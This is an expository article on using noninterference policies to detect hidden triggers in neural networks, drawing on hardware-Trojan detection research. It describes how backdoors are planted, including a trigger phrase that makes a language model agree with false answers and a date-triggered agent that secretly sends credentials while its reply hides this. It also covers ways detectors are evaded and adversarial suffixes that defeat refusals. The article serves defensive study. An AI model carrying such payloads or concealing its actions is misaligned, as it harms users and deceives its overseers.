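# Noninterference as a test for hidden triggers in third-party neural networks

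## What are noninterference and a model backdoor?

Noninterference is a security policy requiring that changes to specified inputs of a computer system never change specified outputs. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for shared systems, such as a computer used by people with and without a secret clearance. A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that somebody planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Because the trigger greatly changes the output when it should have no effect, a noninterference check seems able to detect it. Chip designers already use such checks against hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in designs from outside suppliers.

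### The 1982 definition

Goguen and Meseguer described a machine with several users. Each user issues commands that change the machine's state and sees output that depends on that state. One group of users, G, does not interfere with another group, H, if nothing G does affects what H sees.

The exact definition compares two runs of the machine from the same starting state. The first run executes a sequence of commands, which may come from any users in any order. The second executes the same sequence with every command from G removed. Noninterference holds if, for every possible sequence, each member of H sees the same thing at the end of both runs. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls the removal a purge and reads the definition as a kind of experiment in which a member of H issues a command and tries to work out from the reply whether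 G has been active. The machine is secure if no such experiment can distinguish the real history from the purged one.

This is a strict requirement. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist when the machine starts. If the commands that create, write and delete the file may not interfere with a certain user, the machine must keep reporting to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else does to it. They define a security policy as a set of such noninterference assertions. The usual military policy has one assertion for each pair of clearance levels, stating that users at the higher level never interfere with users at the lower.

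Rushby stresses that the definition of noninterference contains no mechanism. Earlier models described security through access control, meaning rules about who may open which file, and Rushby notes that it is easy to build systems that obey the letter of such rules but are plainly insecure. The definition is convenient for neural networks, which have no files or permissions inside them, because it needs only inputs and outputs.

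So the policy carries over to a single function without much trouble. Write N for the function, x for its whole input, and P for the permitted part of the input, the part that may influence the result. Everything outside P is the untrusted input. N satisfies noninterference when, for every pair of inputs x and x′:

if x and x′ agree on P, then N(x) = N(x′).

*WANILLA* (Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues, 2025), a tool that checks compiled web programs, uses the same form but compares only the parts of the output that the policy covers. Where a policy protects only one aspect of the output, N(x) here stands for that aspect, the protected output.

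The formula and the purge condition are equivalent. An input and its purged version agree on P, so under the formula they give the same output. Conversely, two inputs that agree on P have the same purged version, so if each gives the same output as that version, they give the same output as each other. Somebody who knew only P could therefore in principle compute N(x), since the rest of x doesn't affect the output.

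A single pair of inputs among billions is enough to violate the formula. This strictness suits a search for triggers, because an attacker designs a trigger to be a rare exception. The formula is also written for an N that always gives the same output for the same input, as Goguen and Meseguer's machines do. A language model that picks its words partly at random does not behave this way unless someone fixes the random choices.

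### Secrets and untrusted data

The policy has two standard uses, which *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) treats as instances of one idea. Confidentiality means that secrets do not reach public outputs, and integrity means that untrusted data does not reach trusted outputs. The formula is the same for both, but the part outside P contains secrets in the first case and anything a stranger could have tampered with in the second.

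Scherer and colleagues illustrate confidentiality with a web service that receives a message containing a secret session number, uses the number to check that the request is legitimate, wipes it, and then hands its memory to another company's logging component. The logger receives the same memory contents whatever the session number was, so the secret has not leaked. Their integrity example is a board game on an eight-by-eight grid. The program checks that a player's coordinates are below eight but does not check whether they are negative. A negative coordinate makes the program write outside the board, where it can overwrite trusted text that the program is about to execute as code. Two games with the same trusted text but different moves can then execute different code, which violates the integrity policy.

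Backdoor testing mainly concerns integrity, because the trigger arrives in data that the user has no reason to trust and the user relies on the model's answer. Some backdoors also breach confidentiality, for example by stealing passwords, but the trigger's control over the output is an integrity failure whatever damage follows. Goguen and Meseguer's paper includes an integrity policy, under which the commands that change permissions have an effect only when one designated security officer uses them.

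Researchers have proved that some working software satisfies such policies. Barthe's survey lists machine-checked proofs of integrity and a form of noninterference for seL4, an operating-system kernel. It also lists machine-checked proofs of confidentiality and integrity for a model of the KVM hypervisor, which lets several virtual machines share one computer. These proofs relied on code or designs written to be understood, which nobody has for a trained network.

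### Why one run is never enough

Consider a program of three lines that handles a payment:

```
amount, note = read_payment()
fee = 2 if "zx9" in note else 1
print(amount + fee)
```

Suppose the policy is that only the amount may influence the printed total, so the note is untrusted input. A payment of 100 prints 101 with the note "rent" and 102 with the note "zx9". The violation shows only when the two runs are compared, because the amount is the same but the totals differ. The run that printed 102 doesn't reveal it alone, since a program that charges everybody a fee of 2 would print the same total and obey the policy.

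A tester who knows that the fee should be 1 can tell that 102 is wrong, and a tester who knows the right answer for every input can check runs one at a time without noninterference. Noninterference is useful because the tester doesn't need to know the right fee, only that the note should not affect it. For a neural network, this is much easier to know, since usually nobody can write down the correct output for every input.

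*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave requirements of this sort their name. The paper treats a system as the set of all its possible runs. An ordinary property, such as never writing to the network after reading a file, can be checked on each run separately, and a system satisfies it if every run does. A hyperproperty applies to the set of runs as a whole. The paper's example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets the requirement that its possible outputs be independent of the secret. If the system is restricted to always output the secret bit, it fails the requirement because its output now depends on the secret, even though all its remaining runs were also runs of the original system.

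For a deterministic program, noninterference is one of the more manageable hyperproperties because two finite runs are enough to refute it. By contrast, no finite set of slow runs can refute a limit on average response time, a hyperproperty taken over all of a system's runs, because enough fast runs could still bring the average down. To test noninterference, a tester uses paired runs, in which the two inputs differ only in the untrusted part. If the runs disagree, the program violates noninterference, but agreement is only weak evidence that it holds, as trying "rent" and "gift" in the program above shows.

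### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early example in *BadNets* that is still about the easiest to follow. They took a standard network that reads handwritten digits and added a trigger, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image. They copied some of the training images, brightened that pixel in the copies, gave the copies false labels, and retrained the network on the enlarged set. An attacker free to choose the structure could have used two networks, one to read the digit and one to detect the pixel, with a switch between them. But the customer normally chooses the structure, so *BadNets* tested whether ordinary training could make a single network do both jobs by changing only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

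Gu and colleagues tested the attack on all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. On ordinary images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases it was slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. A customer who tests such a network only on ordinary images will not find the backdoor.

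The example fits the noninterference formula very well. Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so the pixel carries no information about the digit and a policy can declare it untrusted without any loss. The label is the protected output. The test is to light the pixel in a picture of a seven and see whether the label changes. Their road-sign experiment fits less well, because the trigger was a sticker on the sign itself, among pixels that the network has to read. The sticker was about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified more than 90% of stop signs that carried it as speed-limit signs.

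In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model trained to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. In part of the training data, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. The resulting model still answers Lima without the phrase, but agrees with Quito when the phrase is present. The behavior that the trigger switches on, here agreement with a false suggestion, is the payload.

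A trigger can also be a circumstance, such as the year being 2028, which Qin, Hua and colleagues call a semantic trigger to distinguish it from an arbitrary string. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a semantic backdoor into an agent, a language model that acts on the user's computer by issuing commands known as tool calls. The agent works normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. From then on it issues the correct tool call together with an extra one that sends the user's credentials to the attacker, and its written reply mentions only the legitimate work. Pallakonda and colleagues tested the agent on requests that were identical apart from the year, which are in effect paired runs. The choice of protected output matters here, because a tester who compared only the written replies could easily pass this agent, while comparing the tool calls would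 expose the backdoor.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Most people who use neural networks did not train them. Gu and colleagues attributed this to the cost of training, which could take weeks on many processors. Users therefore either paid a cloud company to train a network or downloaded a finished one and adapted it. Nine years later, Pallakonda and colleagues described a similar market for language models. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are cheaper than proprietary ones, and versions adapted for specialized tasks get thousands of downloads from public repositories with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores. *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that developers often release the weights without the full training dataset, which makes an unknown backdoor harder to detect.

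People call such a model a black box in two different situations. With query-only access, the model runs on somebody else's computer, and the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. With unexplained weights, the tester has the weights on disk and can run and inspect them, but does not know how they were trained or what they compute. The ambiguity appears in Pallakonda and colleagues' description of a victim who "has the published weights but treats the model as a black box". That user could inspect the weights but chooses to act like a query-only tester.

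Having the weights makes a large difference when testing for noninterference, even without an explanation of how they work. A tester with the weights has all of N, so whether N ignores its untrusted input is a mathematical question about a known formula. The weights determine the answer, though computing it may be infeasible. This tester can also fix the model's random choices, so that any difference between two runs must come from the inputs. A tester who can only query the model often can't fix them, and has to judge whether two answers differ by chance.

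A query-only tester has answers for only a finite list of inputs. Some function that hides a trigger in an untried input will always match those answers, so agreement between paired runs cannot prove that a model has no trigger unless the tester tries every possible input. This is infeasible for language models. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text, and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, and testing them all at a million queries a second would take about 185,000 years. The search may be shorter in practice because, as Khilar notes, near-variants of a trigger plausibly activate the backdoor too. But the tester also does not know the trigger's length or whether it is a phrase at all.

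## How did information-flow checks find hidden triggers in third-party chips?

Most chip companies buy some of their chips' parts as finished blocks, such as an encryption unit or a processor core, and a dishonest supplier can put a Trojan in a block before selling it. In *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*, Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2017) developed a check for a buyer who has the block's netlist, which lists all its logic gates and the wires between them, but otherwise knows only what the block is supposed to do. They call this "black box knowledge", but it is like having a neural network's weights without an explanation of them, which is much more than query-only access.

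The buyer has no clean copy of the block for comparison and can't count on triggering the Trojan by accident. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Design for Assurance*, give the example of AES-T1000, an encryption circuit from Trust-Hub, a public collection of infected designs that researchers use to test their methods. Its Trojan leaks the secret key when one particular 128-bit message arrives for encryption. A random message has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of triggering it.

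### Treating a secret as a fault

Nahiyan and colleagues took their main tool from factory testing. Chip makers check for stuck-at faults, which are defects that hold a wire permanently at 0 or 1. Software for automatic test pattern generation searches a netlist for inputs that would expose such a fault by making some output depend on whether the wire works or is stuck. In the Trojan check, the buyer names an asset, such as the wire that carries the first bit of the secret key, and uses the software to search for inputs that would expose stuck-at faults on that wire, even though it works properly. If the software can expose both faults at some point in the circuit, the value of the key bit influences that point.

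In effect, the software searches for a pair of runs with the key bit set to 0 in one, 1 in the other, and everything else set the same. It chooses those other settings itself, including whatever input sets off the Trojan, so the buyer doesn't have to guess the trigger.

Memory makes this harder because a circuit's registers store values from one clock cycle to the next, and a key bit may need many cycles to reach an output. Searching every possible sequence of inputs takes too long. Nahiyan and colleagues therefore first assume that the tester can set and read every register directly, and find the registers that the key bit reaches in one step. They then remove direct access to those registers, so that the key bit has to pass through them, and find the registers it reaches next. They repeat this until they reach the chip's outputs or the software finds no further route. The result is a list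 of points that the key bit can reach, with the path to each and the inputs and register values that enable it.

The list doesn't yet show a Trojan, because every working encryption circuit violates strict noninterference. Its ciphertext, which is the encrypted message, must depend on the key. The policy therefore needs a stated exception, which security researchers call declassification. The buyer's high-level knowledge is enough here, since anybody who buys an encryption unit knows that the key may affect the ciphertext. Nahiyan and colleagues trace the wiring backwards from the ciphertext output and collect every register that feeds it. If the key reaches a register outside this set, they flag that register because it has no part in the encryption.

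A Trojan can also send the key out through the ciphertext output. For this case the researchers compare path lengths, because proper encryption passes the key through many gates and a leak passes it through few. An attacker might pad the leak's path with useless gates. The researchers reply that the software that produces the netlist removes redundant logic, but this only covers padding that the software can recognise as redundant, and they report no test on a padded Trojan.

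To check integrity, the software runs the same search in the opposite direction. The asset is now something an attacker would like to control, such as the register that holds a processor's current instruction. The software lists the registers that can influence it, and the buyer flags any that should not be able to.

The check can also recover the trigger. If the trigger is a particular message or count, that value appears among the inputs and register values that open the path. If the trigger is a sequence of messages, those values show only its last stage. In that case, Nahiyan and colleagues look for registers whose output feeds back into their own input, since a circuit needs such a loop to track a sequence. From these registers they reconstruct the trigger's stages and work back to the messages that lead through them.

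### Results on eighteen Trojans

Nahiyan and colleagues tried the method on 18 infected circuits and detected all of them. Twelve had Trojans that leak a key, and six had Trojans that tamper with something. The table gives six of the results. "Points reached" counts the places that the asset can influence or, for the three tampering Trojans at the bottom, the places that can influence the asset.

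| Circuit | What the Trojan does | Trigger | Points reached | Points flagged | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-T700 | Leaks the key through a covert channel | One message | 42 | 16 | 277.1 |
| AES-T2100 | Leaks the key through power consumption | Sequence of messages | 35 | 1 | 350.5 |
| RSA-T100 | Leaks the key through the ciphertext output | One message | 37 | 2 | 19.7 |
| PIC-T100 | Changes which instructions a processor runs | Counter | 17 | 13 | 0.4 |
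| b19-T500 | Changes the current instruction | Sequence of states | 193 | 2 | 211.6 |
| RSA-T400 | Replaces the key | Counter | 34 | 33 | 20.2 |

In PIC-T100, for example, the engineers declared that only the program counter should set the program address. The check found another register that could also change the address, and the values that allowed this showed that it happened when a hidden counter reached 100.

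The design of the test makes the perfect score on 18 circuits less impressive. Nahiyan and colleagues selected Trojans that violate an information-flow policy, and built or modified three of the 18 themselves. Four of the 12 leaking Trojans were always on, so they had no trigger to find. They also reported no results for clean circuits, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

The tampering tests also needed more than high-level knowledge, because somebody had to work out which registers an attacker would want to change and what should legitimately control each one. Nahiyan and colleagues admit that this is less straightforward than naming a key. Commercial tools have the same weakness, since their results depend mainly on the quality of the properties that engineers write by hand, according to Hu and colleagues. Checks for leaks and tampering can also miss a Trojan that only stops the chip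 from working.

The search can also fail. The software may give up on a path that takes too long to explore, which is more likely with long chains of registers. Nahiyan and colleagues argue that an attacker would gain little from points so deep in the circuit, but they offer no evidence. Their software also can't control certain storage elements, although the check prints a warning that names them.

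In *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans*, Maragkou and Jantsch (2023) compared eleven methods and classed only that of Nahiyan and colleagues as suitable for black-box designs. They still concluded that none of the eleven was ready for real-world use, partly because suppliers usually lock their designs to prevent copying. A buyer who can't unlock a design has no netlist, which the Nahiyan method requires.

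### A false alarm and a Trojan that waits

Before presenting their own method, Nahiyan and colleagues showed how earlier checks go wrong. Some looked for a moment when an output was equal or opposite to a secret bit. The researchers tried this on C17, a small standard circuit in which no path leads from the input N1 to the output N23. The tool still reported a leak, because it had used the other inputs to make N23 match N1. As the researchers write the property, it always holds, since two single bits are always either equal or opposite. Showing influence would have required comparing two runs in which only N1 changed.

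The same tools could examine only a limited number of clock cycles. Nahiyan and colleagues started with AES-T1100, whose Trojan acts after four particular messages arrive in order, and the tool easily found both the Trojan and its trigger. They then added a counter that made the Trojan wait another 2²⁰ cycles, about a million, after the fourth message, and the tool missed it. The developers of these checks had suggested resetting the chip before it reached the limit, but the modified Trojan kept its count through a reset. These changes made the circuit only 0.4% larger than the original infected one.

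Their own method found the modified Trojan in 364.5 seconds, compared with 362.9 for the original. The wait added almost no time because the method can set registers directly and doesn't have to run the clock until the counter fills up.

*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to prove that earlier inputs don't affect an accelerator's results. The method feeds the same inputs to two copies of the circuit but lets a solver choose any starting state for each. One copy can therefore start with its Trojan about to act while the other's is dormant, however long the trigger sequence would have been. If the solver can make the copies disagree, something other than the current input is influencing the result. A proof that they always agree shows that no earlier input matters. Combining two copies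 into one larger system to compare two runs is known as self-composition.

The policy is noninterference, with the circuit's history treated as the untrusted input. It suits circuits whose result for one input never depends on earlier inputs, as is normal for encryption units. Duque Antón and colleagues detected all 28 Trust-Hub Trojans they tested, 27 because copies of the circuit gave different results and one through a separate search for circuitry that the inputs never reach. They also proved clean versions of the circuits free of this sort of Trojan. There were two false alarms, both in RSA encryption circuits, and each proof took one to three seconds. This is stronger evidence than the earlier 18 detections because it includes tests on clean circuits.

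The method doesn't suit a processor, which is supposed to remember what it did before. Duque Antón and colleagues also left out three circuits whose Trojans react to the current input alone. Both copies receive that input, so the Trojan would act in both and their outputs would still match. Many neural-network backdoors work this way. The bright pixel in *BadNets* is part of the image the network is classifying, so a check that varies only the history would miss it.

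### Following labels through the gates

Label tracking, also called taint analysis, needs only one copy of the circuit. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form. Every wire gets an extra bit, called a label, that records whether restricted data may have influenced it, and extra logic at each gate computes the output's label from the inputs' labels. The tester labels the restricted input, runs the circuit and checks whether the label reaches the protected output.

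The extra logic has to decide whether to label a gate's output. For an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, a crude rule labels the output whenever either input has a label. This raises a false alarm when input a has a label and input b is an unlabelled 0, because the output is 0 whatever a is. A precise rule also uses the input values and leaves the output unlabelled in this case.

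Precise rules at every gate still don't make the whole circuit precise. Fan and colleagues give this example:

```
a = c AND d
b = (NOT c) AND d
y = a AND b
```

Since a and b can never both be 1, y is always 0 and c has no effect on it. But c affects a and b separately, so when c is 0 and d is 1, the label travels from c to y. Each gate's rule is correct for that gate but doesn't account for how a and b are related.

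Labels cause false alarms, but they don't miss real influence in the runs that the tester tries. If a different value of the restricted data would have changed a run's output, the label reaches that output even though nobody tried the other value. This is a big advantage when looking for triggers. In the payment program from the previous section, testing the note "rent" would be enough to show that notes can affect the total, without anyone guessing "zx9". This works only if the trigger is in the labelled data. If the tester labels a key and the trigger is a particular message, the test still has to include that message.

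On the largest processor core that Fan and colleagues tested, precise labels made the design 5.81 times as large and slowed its simulation by a factor of about 144. Crude labels caused a larger slowdown on average, 67-fold compared with 35-fold for precise labels, because most of the time was spent checking false alarms. Fan and colleagues start with crude labels and make them precise only where a false alarm shows the need, which cuts the average slowdown to a factor of 1.79. They expect this to work for other designs because the protected output is usually small compared with the whole circuit, so most of the labels never need to be precise.

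Gate-level information-flow tracking, which applies this technique to individual logic gates, was already in use against Trojans when Nahiyan and colleagues wrote. Testers labelled the key and raised an alarm if the label reached any output except the ciphertext. This check misses a Trojan that leaks the key through the ciphertext output, because the label reaches that output in both clean and infected circuits. The label shows only that the key influenced the output, not whether the influence came from encryption or a leak. Nahiyan and colleagues therefore added their comparison of path lengths. They tested it on two Trojans of this sort and caught both, but two cases are weak evidence for the only part of their method that deals with a valid flow and a malicious flow on the same path.

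Labels can also spread until they are useless, a problem known as taint explosion. Engineers often make a chip testable by linking its registers into a long chain through which they can shift values in and out. In test mode, a label on one register spreads along the chain to all the others. A tester could avoid this by tracking labels only in normal operation, but could then miss Trojans that act through the test circuitry. Nahiyan and colleagues' method caught one such Trojan in Trust-Hub.

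### Looking for wires that hardly matter

Other tools need no policy and look for the trigger itself. VeriTrust flags inputs that appear redundant while engineers run their usual tests. FANCI, short for Functional Analysis for Nearly-unused Circuit Identification, needs no tests and flags wires that almost never affect an output, as measured by their control value. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) defines a wire's control value as the fraction of all input combinations for which flipping that wire changes the output. FANCI estimates this fraction from a sample, usually of 32,768 combinations.

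Suppose a switch uses two selector wires to pass one of four data wires to its output. A wire's control value is the fraction of cases in which it affects the output, so each data wire has a value of 0.25 and each selector has 0.5. If someone adds 64 hidden selector wires that change the output only when they match a secret code, those wires have control values around 2⁻⁶³, low enough to stand out. Waksman reports that, on Trust-Hub circuits, FANCI wrongly flagged about 8% of wires in the smallest group of designs and under 1% in the others.

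A single input wire satisfies noninterference exactly when its control value is zero. FANCI, though, flags wires with values near zero, because engineers don't usually connect a wire that does nothing. A sample of 32,768 combinations will almost certainly miss a 64-bit code, so the hidden wires will seem to have no effect. Somebody testing noninterference with that sample would therefore pass the same wires that FANCI flags.

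*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, by Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, describes a 2013 contest in which FANCI did well against backdoors built to evade it. Research teams from several continents could design whatever circuits they liked, and the defenders had about three days to check them all, with roughly an hour of manual work on each. The defenders found every stealthy backdoor, including one that waited for a 66-bit code. They missed most of the backdoors that were often active, such as one that the reset signal switched on. This was expected, since FANCI looks for rarity, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching a backdoor that is often active. Some of the larger designs were too slow to analyse completely.

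In *DeTrust* (2014), Zhang, Yuan and Xu showed that an attacker who knows how these tools work can rearrange a trigger so that its parts look like ordinary logic, without changing what the Trojan does. FANCI no longer flagged the redesigned Trojans at its recommended setting, and making it sensitive enough to catch them produced false-alarm rates between 30.8% and 44.1% on five circuits. In a separate test, VeriTrust missed all ten redesigned Trojans. Zhang and colleagues advised designers to start from the parts of a chip that most need protection and use information-flow checks to find the circuitry that can affect them. That seems right to the extent that attackers can change how a trigger looks much more easily than they can do without its influence on their target.

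### What a neural network lacks

The hardware checks relied on named assets, sparse wiring and a list of legitimate paths. In a neural network, a tester can name only some of the assets. The inputs and outputs often have clear meanings, so a tester can name a corner pixel as untrusted input and the label as protected output, but nothing inside the network corresponds to a key wire or a program address register. A trigger such as the year being 2028 may not have a fixed place in the input either, since a text can convey the year in many ways.

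Neural networks mostly lack the sparse wiring that helps these checks on chips. In the C17 circuit, the netlist alone shows that N1 cannot affect N23. In an AES circuit, a key bit reached 42 points, few enough to sort. But in a standard fully connected layer, every unit receives a value from every unit in the layer before, so after two such layers the wiring rules out almost nothing. Simple label tracking would mark nearly everything, much as it does in a chip's test chain. FANCI's reasoning also works less well, because a connection that hardly matters is suspicious in a circuit that an engineer wired on purpose but ordinary in a network where training adjusts millions of weights at once.

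The buyer of an encryption unit knows that the key belongs in the ciphertext and in the registers that feed it, but nobody has a similar list of legitimate paths for the inside of a trained network. The stop sign and the sticker on it pass through the same layers to the same label. A shared path like this defeated gate-level tracking on a few Trojans, and it is normal in a neural network. Path length doesn't help either, because every route from input to output in a plain layered network has the same number of steps.

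Comparing two copies doesn't require any of this knowledge of the interior. Duque Antón and colleagues used the wiring to split their proof into small steps, which is partly why it ran in seconds, but they only needed to know whether two copies with the same permitted input can ever behave differently. The same question makes sense for a neural network, if someone can specify which part of the input is permitted.

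## What would a noninterference policy for a neural network say?

To apply the noninterference formula, the tester must specify which part of the input may influence the network and which output nothing else may influence. *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (Mastroeni, 2013), a survey of weaker forms of noninterference, treats these as separate choices. The buyer of an encryption chip can take both from a description of the product. But for a network that reads photographs or text, testers tend to fail at specifying them, before they attempt a proof or a test.

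### When nothing in the input is trusted

A trigger could be anywhere in the input, so the cautious choice is to trust none of it. The permitted part P is then empty, so any two inputs agree on it, and the formula requires N(x) = N(x′) for every pair. Only a constant function satisfies this, so a digit reader would have to give the same answer for every picture. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) restates noninterference for neural networks and notes this special case.

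Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that a weaker policy, requiring only that small changes to the input never change the label, fails in the same way. A long series of small changes can turn any picture into any other, such as a seven into a one. If none of these changes may alter the label, every picture must get the same label.

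A usable policy therefore has to let some information through, as the policy for encryption chips let the ciphertext through. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) write in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* that realistic security requirements typically violate noninterference.

*Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands's survey of deliberate exceptions to noninterference, describes a common form for weaker policies. The tester sorts inputs into groups and requires the same output for every input in a group. Under strict noninterference, all values of the restricted data belong to one group. If a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even, the odd numbers form one group and the even numbers another. For a neural network, most of the specification consists of choosing these groups. They must be small enough that a useful network can satisfy the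 policy, but large enough that a network with a hidden trigger would violate it.

### A network with four inputs

Suppose a lender buys a network that computes

N = a − b + 10 · ReLU(t1 + t2 − 1)

and approves a loan if N is greater than 0. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs a and b are the applicant's income and debts, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The inputs t1 and t2 are bits of metadata, such as whether the form came from a phone and whether it arrived on a Sunday. Without the last term, the network would approve anyone whose income exceeds their debts. The last term is a backdoor, and its trigger is both bits being 1.

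| t1 | t2 | N | Applicant with a = 0.2, b = 0.7 | Applicant with a = 0.7, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a − b | −0.5, refused | 0.5, approved |
| 1 | 0 | a − b | −0.5, refused | 0.5, approved |
| 0 | 1 | a − b | −0.5, refused | 0.5, approved |
| 1 | 1 | a − b + 10 | 9.5, approved | 10.5, approved |

The lender's policy lets income and debts, but not metadata, influence the decision. The network violates it, because the applicant in the fourth column is refused with one setting of the metadata and approved with another. But an obvious test, starting with both bits at 0 and flipping one at a time, shows no change, even in the score, because t1 + t2 − 1 is then 0. The tester finds the trigger only by setting both bits to 1, or by starting with one already at 1 and flipping the other.

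The last column shows why the choice of protected output matters. The lender approves this applicant with or without the trigger, so comparing decisions doesn't reveal the trigger, even though it raises the score from 0.5 to 10.5. A tester who can see scores will notice the trigger with any applicant, but one who sees only decisions needs an applicant whom the network would otherwise refuse.

Comparing more of the output makes a test more sensitive but also produces more false alarms. For a language model, comparing whole replies would flag every change of wording, while comparing only a list of forbidden actions would miss any payload the tester hadn't thought of. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) takes a middle option, protecting the model's decisions to refuse a request, use a tool, write to memory or route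 a request under some policy, while leaving its wording free to vary. This would cover the credential-stealing agent in *SilentCall*, whose payload is a tool call, but not a coding assistant that writes insecure code when its input contains a trigger, because that payload is in the text.

### Fields that should not matter

The simplest repair, as in the lender's policy, is to limit the untrusted input to a field that should have no effect, such as a date, metadata or the corner of an image. Boetius and Leue formalise a policy of this kind as dependency fairness, which requires that two applicants who differ only in one sensitive attribute get the same classification.

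They also call it overly simplistic as a definition of fairness, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network. A buyer who is sure that a field should never matter can likewise keep it from acting as a trigger by deleting it, or setting it to a constant, before the network receives it. This takes less work than testing and is effective whatever the weights contain.

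Deleting a field doesn't remove the same information from elsewhere in the input. An agent with no date field can still read the year in an email, and a proof about the date field doesn't cover the email. So a policy about one field seems most useful where the model needs that field. An agent needs the date to schedule a meeting, but the date should not affect where it sends passwords. The tester can leave the date in the input and limit the protected output to tool calls that handle passwords.

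Testing a field can also be worthwhile when the buyer intends to delete it. If a supplier's network changes its decisions sharply in response to a field with no purpose, the buyer has a reason to distrust the rest of the network.

### Inputs that mean the same thing

Text often has no field that a tester can set aside, because the trigger may be in the sentence the model has to read. Pant and colleagues therefore group inputs by meaning. Their policy, Semantic-Faithful Control, requires that two untrusted texts with the same task-relevant content lead to the same protected decisions. A model may refuse a harmful request and accept a harmless one, but its decision may not depend on how the request is worded. They reject a stricter rule that would allow untrusted text no influence at all, because it would rule out ordinary question answering.

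This policy covers Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", if the tester accepts that the phrase adds nothing to a question about the capital of Peru, and if the policy protects the model's answer as well as its actions. It doesn't clearly cover the year 2028, because a request made in 2028 differs in content from one made in 2027. A policy about the date field covers the year but not the phrase. An attacker who expects a test based on meaning can choose a trigger that changes the meaning of the request.

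The policy also has to specify which texts mean the same thing. Pant and colleagues start with a narrow rule that covers only changes of encoding, such as look-alike characters, text converted to base64 (a way of writing data in plain letters and digits), and added meaningless strings. A looser rule, such as "roughly the same meaning", would bring back the problem of tiny changes, since a series of slight rewordings can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

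Even under the narrow rule, models without a backdoor can fail. A model that can't read base64 will respond differently to a request in that form. Pant and colleagues give a more serious example, the universal adversarial suffixes that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. An optimisation program finds these strings, and adding one to a harmful request can make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. They work on several models that developers had trained to refuse such requests, without anyone having planted a trigger.

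Pant and colleagues argue that no model that processes trusted instructions and untrusted text together can be guaranteed to satisfy their policy, partly because finite training can't cover the unlimited ways to encode a single request. Their argument doesn't show that every model violates the policy. But the suffixes show that real models do, so a violation is poor evidence of a planted backdoor.

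### Stated exceptions

A model that summarises documents has to depend on the document, even if a stranger wrote it. The policy can allow for this with declassification. Write L(x) for the information in the untrusted part that may pass. The policy becomes:

if x and x′ agree on P, and L(x) = L(x′), then N(x) = N(x′).

Strictly speaking, declassification releases secrets, and researchers call the matching exception for untrusted data endorsement. The formula is the same for both.

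A network with a trigger can pass under some choices of L. Suppose the lender lets t1 affect the decision, so L is the value of t1. The backdoored network still violates the policy, because two forms with t1 = 1 can get different decisions depending on t2. Suppose instead that L is the number of metadata bits that are 1, which might sound reasonable for estimating risk. Only one setting has two such bits, so it is never compared with any other setting, and the backdoored network passes.

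An exception can also be much wider than it looks. Sabelfeld and Sands explain that an exception's effect depends only on which inputs it distinguishes. If a policy permits a program to release a scrambled version of a password, and every password scrambles to a different result, the policy also accepts a program that prints the password. A tester could make the same mistake with a language model by permitting its output to depend on anything in a document's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the document inside a model. If every document has a different embedding, no two documents count as the same, and every network passes.

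Programming languages that support these policies mark each exception with an explicit statement, which an auditor can find and read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) does this for programs that call language models. A network's weights contain no such statements, so the tester can specify what information may pass but can't see what the network uses it for. If the policy lets a document influence its summary, it also lets a trigger phrase in the document influence the summary. Hardware testers had the same difficulty with Trojans that leaked a key through the ciphertext.

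For payloads that leak data, robust declassification may be a better policy. It lets a program release secrets but requires that an attacker who interferes learn no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers give the example p := u × s, where s is secret and the attacker can read p and change u, which starts at 0. An attacker who only watches sees p = 0 and learns nothing, but one who sets u to 1 learns s. Here u works like a trigger and the release of s like a payload. An agent could satisfy this policy and still send a password to the site that needs it, as long as no outsider can influence what it sends or where.

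### Small effects and tolerances

Wurm considers exact noninterference the wrong specification for a trained network. If the restricted part of the input was correlated with anything in the training data, the network will depend on it slightly and fail the policy, though usually by far too little to matter.

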